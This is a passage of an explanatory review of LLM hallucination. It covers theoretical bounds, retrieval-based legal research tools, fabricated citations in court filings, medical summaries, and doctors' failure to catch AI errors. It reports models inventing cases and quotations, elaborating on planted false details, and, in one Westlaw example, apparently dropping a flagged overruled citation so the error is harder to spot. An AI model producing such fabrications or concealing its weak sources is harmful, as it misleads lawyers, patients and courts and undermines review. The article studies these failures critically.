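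The assumption of equal likelihood holds for birthdays but not for everything a model might say. It fails for sums, for example, because a model that has learned arithmetic can correctly add two numbers it has never seen together. Das and Srivastava tested a case that broke their assumptions, using very simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of new text that judges rejected as implausible for a review closely followed the share of output that was new. But these models choose each word based on at most the previous six, so the result is weak evidence about current chatbots.

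### Questions built to defeat a model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, give an argument that doesn't depend on calibration or training data. They count any output other than a question's single correct answer as a hallucination. They then lay out a table with a row for every model at each stage of its training and a column for every possible question. The table below, with invented entries, shows the first three rows and columns.

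| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Model 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Constructed truth | No | No | Yes |

The bottom row reverses the answers on the diagonal. It differs from Model 1 on question 1, from Model 2 on question 2 and from Model 3 on question 3. Continuing this way gives a set of "correct" answers on which every listed model makes at least one error. More training doesn't help, because the better-trained version is already on the list. When questions have more than two possible answers, Xu and colleagues can also choose each correct answer to differ from the answers of every model up to that point on the list. Model 3 is then wrong on question 3 and every later question, so it makes infinitely many errors.

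The proof is valid, but Xu and colleagues constructed its ground truth to disagree with the models. That ground truth doesn't describe our world, so the proof gives no reason to think that a model must be wrong about the capital of Peru.

Some real problems have no program that solves every case. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Mohsin and colleagues point out that programmers ask chatbots much the same thing when they ask whether a loop will end. But the proof applies to a model that must always answer yes or no. A cautious model could say yes after running the loop to its end, say no after finding a proof that the loop never ends, and otherwise decline to answer. It would leave some questions unanswered without stating a falsehood. Xu and colleagues also accept that a model does not hallucinate if it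 never answers.

A model can fail on infinitely many questions and still rarely make an error. Suppose half of the questions users ask are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three, and so on. A model that fails on every question longer than 30 words fails on infinitely many questions, but only about one in a billion of the questions users ask would be that long.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that, with enough accurate training data, the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily small, even though the set of failures remains infinite. Their proof uses a program that memorises the answer to every short question. There are about 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> strings of 20 letters and spaces, so nobody could build such a program for questions of realistic length. The theorem shows that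 infinitely many possible errors need not mean frequent errors, but it doesn't show how to make errors rare in practice.

### Does retrieval get around the proofs?

Kalai and colleagues write that their analysis also applies to models that search. This is formally true because the inequality holds for any system that assigns probabilities to answers. But retrieval changes the values in the inequality. If the lease is in the model's input and the model can tell the correct notice period from wrong ones, its misjudgement rate on that question is close to zero, so the bound no longer requires any errors.

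Kalai and colleagues base their specific warning about search on scoring rules that reward guessing, which developers can change, rather than on this bound. They also mention mistakes that no search would fix. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time. A reasoning model from the same company spelled the word out and found one. In OpenAI's summary of the work, they add that accuracy will never reach 100%, with or without search, because some questions have no available answer. That limits how many questions a system can answer correctly, but the system doesn't have to answer the rest.

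Kalai and Vempala found no clear statistical reason for a model to add claims that a supplied document doesn't support, since software that can compare the answer with the document can filter those claims out. Models did add such claims in the tests of citations and summaries, but this is a failure of current models and checks rather than a consequence of the theorem.

Xu and colleagues go further and call their main theorem "inapplicable" to models with outside knowledge, because such models learn about the truth from more than training examples. This concedes slightly too much, because a model with a fixed database is still a computer program, so the diagonal construction would produce a set of "correct" answers that the model gets wrong. But those answers would have to contradict the database, so they are not the answers the user wants if the database is accurate.

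### What a supervisor can afford to check

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, argue that retrieval shifts the obstacle without removing it. They imagine someone asking what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The model should report the conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't. A model that receives only the question can't respond correctly in both cases, because its input is the same in each.

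Retrieval removes that difficulty, since the documents will differ. But the model still needs rewards from a supervisor to learn to use them properly. If the supervisor can spend only five minutes on each answer, and checking the claim about Dr Yamamoto takes an hour, a true report and an invented one will look the same and earn the same reward. Mason and Anand conclude that training can't teach the model to give the answer when the study exists and decline when it doesn't.

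Adding more judges doesn't help if each one receives only the text or verdict that the previous one passed on. This is a fair criticism of systems in which one language model grades another's output without checking the sources.

The conclusion depends on how hard an answer is to check. Confirming a quoted clause in a lease takes a minute, so the argument doesn't apply to that task. The argument also considers only the rewards for answers that are too hard to check. A developer could train the model on thousands of easier cases and hope that what it learns carries over to the harder ones. The proof doesn't rule this out, although the evidence on such transfer is mixed. Oddly for a theorem about learning, Mason and Anand limit the argument to supervision during use and exclude training in which people can take as long as they need.

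A supervisor could also penalise every answer that takes too many resources to check. The model would then learn to decline the question about Dr Yamamoto whether or not the study exists. It wouldn't meet Mason and Anand's definition of honesty, which requires the model to answer when an answer exists, but it wouldn't invent anything. So when resources for checking are limited, the model can still avoid hallucinating, though it will have to leave some answerable questions unanswered.

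Their experiment supports using limited checking effort to verify sources. They gave four small models 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, and replaced the fabrications they caught with a refusal. Without checks, 75.8% of responses were acceptable. Checking the 30% of responses that the models' internal probabilities marked as most doubtful raised this to 90.2%. But those probabilities were misleading for citations, because they indicated higher confidence in invented references than in real ones. Looking up whether cited sources existed raised the total to 91.8%.

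### Answers that a system only looks up

A system that avoids hallucination is simple to build. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold and sums such as 3 + 8, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else. The program also meets the condition Das and Srivastava identified, except for the sums, which the calculator gets right by following rules.

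Suppose a hospital uses software to look up maximum drug doses. A nurse chooses the drug and the patient's age group from menus, and the software displays the matching entry from the hospital's own table, or "not listed". The theorems do not rule out a hallucination rate of zero for this system. The table may contain a mistake, but pharmacists can check a few thousand entries one by one, while nobody can check everything a language model might write.

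The system becomes less reliable when nurses can type questions freely, because a language model then has to match each question to an entry and may confuse two drugs with similar names. If 700 questions a day have an entry and the model picks the wrong one once in 200 times, the nurses will see three or four wrong entries a day. Displaying the drug's name beside the dose would let them catch many of these errors, since each entry is still correct for the drug it names.

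Some questions have no entry, such as whether a dose is safe for a patient with failing kidneys who takes four other medicines. The system must either decline or generate an answer that nobody has written before. Xu and colleagues argue that language models should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without aids such as knowledge bases and human control. The advice is sensible, but their theorem supports it only weakly, because it doesn't indicate how often the model would be wrong about such patients. The hospital would have to measure that on its own cases, and a test of practical size can't confirm a very low error rate.

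## How the remedies have performed in law and medicine

Lawyers and doctors use language models, often in products that combine retrieval with other remedies. Tests of these products and court records of their mistakes show how well the remedies work in practice.

### Legal research tools

American lawyers do much of their research on two databases, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. In late 2023 both companies introduced chatbots that search legal documents before answering. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

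In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims in spring 2024. They prepared 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't choose questions based on how the tools performed. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exams. Another 70 concerned law that differs between courts or had recently changed, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 had a false premise. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached a solar panel.

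The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. They graded an answer as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, missed the point of the question or gave correct information without a citation. Another grader independently marked 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade on 85% of them.

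| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4 without documents hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). All three tools hallucinated less often, but Ask Practical Law AI did so mainly because it left most questions without a complete answer. It searches only Thomson Reuters' own practice guides, so it often lacked the case or statute it needed. Magesh and colleagues found that direct answers from it and the Westlaw tool were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

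The comparison may also overstate the benefit of retrieval, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made it guess more. Answer length also affected the results. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, so Westlaw's had more chances to contain at least one error.

In a typical failure, a tool cited a real case for something it doesn't say. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the money, but the Supreme Court had held the opposite. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited the decision that struck the law down. When asked for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered a real case that another judge had decided. Lexis+ AI's two citations were "hallucination-free"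 only in the sense that the decisions exist.

Magesh and colleagues looked for likely causes of each tool's hallucinations by comparing its answers with the documents it had retrieved. Some hallucinations had more than one cause. Poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. Better search would have helped Lexis+ AI much more than Westlaw, which often retrieved useful documents but misread them.

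One apparent safeguard may have made errors harder to spot. Westlaw marks overruled cases with a red flag, and its tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the statement first and then left out the flagged citation, the one clue that would have led a lawyer to the mistake. They couldn't confirm this because they couldn't see inside the product.

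The questions were deliberately hard, so a law firm can't use these rates to estimate how often its own searches would go wrong. Because the test had only 202 questions, Westlaw's true rate on questions like these could be anywhere from about 27% to 40%, but even the low end is high enough to refute a claim of nearly zero.

### The vendors' response and newer products

Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research, so the first version of the study covered only the company's Practical Law tool. The company granted access after that version came out. Mike Dahn, who led product management for Westlaw, replied that the company's internal tests had found about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions customers ask. Customers' questions may well be easier than the researchers', but outsiders couldn't check the 90% figure.

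LexisNexis released a second version of its tool and narrowed its claim, writing that "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, compared vendors' past and present marketing and concluded that most had overclaimed and later backed down, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

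LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution because the products have changed since 2024. But better figures for the two big vendors are hard to find, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (June 2026) still gave a hallucination rate of 17% to 33% for legal research tools with retrieval.

The nearest thing to a retest is an October 2025 study by the testing company Vals AI, which compared human lawyers with ChatGPT and three legal research tools from smaller companies (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The results suggest that a general chatbot with web search can do about as well as a specialised tool. The study didn't test Lexis+ AI or Westlaw, so it doesn't show whether either has improved.

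Errors from professional tools still reach the courts. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, quotes the court's warning that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

### When better search doesn't bring better answers

A commercial product's parts are hidden, so outsiders can't swap one search method for another and compare the results. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, built their own system to make such comparisons. They took 1,039 questions that Korean citizens had sent to the Ministry of Economy and Finance, along with the officials' answers. They combined three search methods, two rerankers and two language models into 12 versions of the system.

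Each version first found 200 passages of law, then reranked them and gave the best 20 to the model. GPT-4o judged whether the model's answer matched the official's conclusion and reasoning. It judged every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and Kim and Lee counted the result as inconclusive if the two verdicts differed.

| Model | Retrieval | Correct | Incorrect | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
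| GPT-4o | None | 10.4% | 48.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | Six versions | 12.5–13.8% | 41.2–43.4% | 43.2–46.3% |
| EXAONE-3.5 | None | 9.5% | 58.6% | 31.9% |
| EXAONE-3.5 | Six versions | 11.3–14.4% | 24.2–28.0% | 60.0–61.5% |

Every version with retrieval beat the same model without it, but only slightly, in large part due to poor search results. For more than half of the questions, the 200 passages included none of the laws that the official had cited, probably because citizens describe their situation in everyday words rather than the language of statutes.

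Kim and Lee compared questions within each version. They estimated how the chance of a correct answer changed with the share of relevant laws that appeared among the 200 passages, after allowing for how well the top 20 were ranked. Surprisingly, in eight of the 12 versions, finding more of the relevant laws was associated with fewer correct answers, though in one of the eight the effect was almost zero. They conclude that too much retrieved material can overwhelm a model.

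This only weakly supports that conclusion. The effect was statistically significant in only two of the 12 versions, and in four it was in the opposite direction. The model also always received 20 passages, no matter how many relevant ones the search had found, so passages 21 to 200 can't have overwhelmed it. A more likely explanation may be that questions involving many findable laws are harder in some other way.

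The evidence on ranking is stronger. In all six versions with GPT-4o, incorrect answers were significantly less common when the relevant laws ranked near the top. Which passages the model receives therefore matters, as well as how many relevant ones the search finds. Even good ranking would leave many errors. GPT-4o, which also served as the judge, attributed over 70% of its own errors to misinterpreting the law and under 30% to retrieving the wrong one, though a lawyer might divide them differently.

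### Invented citations in court

The best-known failures are court filings that cite nonexistent cases. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six cases that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked about them, the lawyers supplied copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

Charlotin has kept a public list of such decisions since 2025. It had 712 entries in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

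The number of new cases seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. But part of the fall may disappear, because more cases from recent months will presumably turn up. The four quarterly figures and the 712 earlier entries add up to 2,102, which leaves 232 cases unaccounted for. These are probably older decisions he learned about late.

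Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed. It also can't show an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. If lawyers used AI three times as often and it made mistakes half as often, the number of cases would still rise by half. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered".

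The list is also a poor test of retrieval. Vaquill AI examined the list's 587 American entries involving lawyers in October 2026 and found that 466 didn't identify the tool. Of the 117 that did, about 57 named ChatGPT or a GPT model and roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. Many of the filings probably came from chatbots that hadn't searched anything, but the entries seldom include that detail. One can conclude only that legal products have hallucinated too.

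People representing themselves account for most of the American entries (885 of 1,492). In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) classifies 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected British incidents as involving people representing themselves and 18% as involving lawyers. He warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors.

A controlled test can measure how often models hallucinate citations, because the total number of citations is known. Researchers at Princeton's CITP gave eight generations of free ChatGPT models about 100 legal drafting tasks and checked the more than 8,000 citations they produced. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than earlier GPT-4o models. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so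 a court would have more to check. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and later models may have reversed the trend.

### Retrieval and fine-tuning on medical questions

In medicine, how much retrieval helps depends heavily on the question, as Guangzhi Xiong and colleagues showed in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2024). They compared models with and without retrieval on 7,663 questions with fixed answer options. These are the shares that GPT-4 got right.

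| Questions | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam (MedQA) | 84.0% | 82.8% |
| Indian medical entrance exams (MedMCQA) | 69.8% | 66.7% |
| Medical subjects in MMLU | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| Findings of research papers (PubMedQA) | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| Biomedical yes-or-no questions (BioASQ) | 84.3% | 92.6% |

Retrieval raised the average from about 73% to 80%, but nearly all of the gain came from the research questions. Each PubMedQA question is based on a particular paper, and the system searched a collection that included abstracts from PubMed, the main index of medical research. A model is unlikely to remember one paper among millions, so finding the abstract helped greatly. The exam questions test textbook knowledge, most of which GPT-4 already had, and on these the extra passages did slightly more harm than good.

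Bhagyajit Pingua and colleagues compared retrieval, fine-tuning and the two combined in *Medical LLMs: Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), using five small open models and a set of questions about diseases and treatments. Retrieval, with or without fine-tuning, generally beat fine-tuning alone. However, the automatic scores measured how closely an answer resembled a reference answer. An answer can resemble the reference and still give the wrong dose, so the scores are weak evidence of which approach makes the fewest dangerous errors.

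### Summaries of patient records

Hospitals also use language models to write notes and summaries from source text supplied to the model, so it doesn't need to search. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (2025), Elham Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences of generated notes against the consultations they described. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The omission rate was 3.45%. Several of the researchers worked for Tortus, which sells software of this kind.

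In *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), Christopher Williams and colleagues compared summaries written by a model with those written by physicians. Doctors reviewed one of each for 100 hospital stays, without knowing which was which. The model's summaries averaged 2.91 errors, compared with 1.82 for the physicians'. Reviewers liked the two about equally and rated the potential for harm as low for both, though somewhat higher for the model's.

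### False details in the prompt

Medical records contain mistakes, and a model should notice if a doctor's question mentions a test that doesn't exist. In a 2025 paper in *Communications Medicine*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested whether six models would notice such errors. They wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. Doctors checked the cases before the models received them.

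Depending on the model, 50% to 82% of responses repeated the false detail or elaborated on it, for example by explaining what the imaginary test result meant. Adding an instruction to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty reduced the average rate from 66% to 44%. The rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six models, fell from 53% to 23%. Removing the randomness from the models' choice of words made no significant difference.

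A warning is easy to add and clearly worth including, but a model that still accepts almost a quarter of invented details needs another safeguard. For laboratory tests, software could simply look up each name in the hospital's own catalogue and ask the doctor about any it doesn't find. The models in the study are now old, and every case contained a false detail, so the experiment doesn't show whether the warning made models flag genuine but unusual findings as doubtful.

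### Why the rates can't be ranked

These percentages look comparable and aren't, because the researchers counted different things.

| Study | Unit | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Answer to a hard legal question | Any false statement or unsupported citation | 17–33% |
| Princeton CITP | Citation in a legal draft | A hallucinated citation | 6.57% (GPT-5.1) |
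| Asgari and colleagues | Sentence in a clinical note | Content the consultation doesn't support | 1.47% |
| Omar and colleagues | Response to a case with a planted falsehood | Accepting the falsehood | 66% on average, without a warning |

Changing the unit of measurement can reverse the ranking of error rates. If a clinical note has 30 sentences and each has an independent 1.47% chance of a hallucination, about 36% of notes contain at least one, which is higher than Westlaw's rate per answer. Likewise, at GPT-5.1's rate, a brief with ten citations would have about an even chance of including at least one that is hallucinated. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower both figures.

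The difficulty of the questions also differs. On HalluHard's hard questions about law and medicine, two leading models with web search hallucinated 29% to 49% of their claims. These figures don't show that medical notes, with an error rate of 1.47% per sentence, are the safer use. A buyer can compare two products only if they were tested on the same questions, with the same graders and the same definition of an error.

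### Do professionals catch the errors?

Vendors and regulators usually leave the final decision to a person, such as the lawyer who signs the brief or the doctor who approves the message. This works only if that person notices the mistakes.

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Joshua Biro and colleagues measured how often doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty primary-care doctors answered 18 simulated patient messages, starting from drafts they could edit. Four of the drafts contained errors that could harm the patient. On average the doctors missed about two-thirds of these errors, and they sent between 35% and 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. The study was small and used a simulation. Doctors may take more care with real patients, but they may also be busier.

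Experience helps doctors catch AI errors, but not enough to make their review reliable. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms, each with a suggestion that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%. The suggestions seem to have influenced the radiologists' own judgement, so their review was far from an independent check. Multiplying the AI's error rate by the radiologists' would therefore make the combination look much safer than it is, as it would for two automated checks that share a blind spot.

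Lawyers have a strong incentive to check their citations because courts fine and suspend those who don't, but some still miss invented cases. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a *Guardian* report about a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited a made-up case in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case had come from an AI answer in an internet search.

Scientific publishing provides evidence on a much larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audits 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimates that 146,932 citations were hallucinated in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journal reviewers caught only a fraction of them. Anyone can look up a reference in a minute, so the rest probably got through because few people check.

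*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, a non-profit organisation, for checking AI's work against court records. Someone still has to read each real case the AI cites to see whether it supports the argument.

Even a direct warning doesn't ensure that anyone does this. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing didn't exist. He submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place, even though he led the AI subcommittee at a firm that had written rules on AI and had trained over 200 staff. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

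Magesh and colleagues point out that properly checking every statement also takes much of the time the tool was meant to save. A firm or hospital that relies on human review should therefore measure how many errors its staff catch, for example by adding known errors to practice documents that they check under normal time pressure. If staff find a third, as the doctors in Biro's study did, review removes some errors but leaves most in place.
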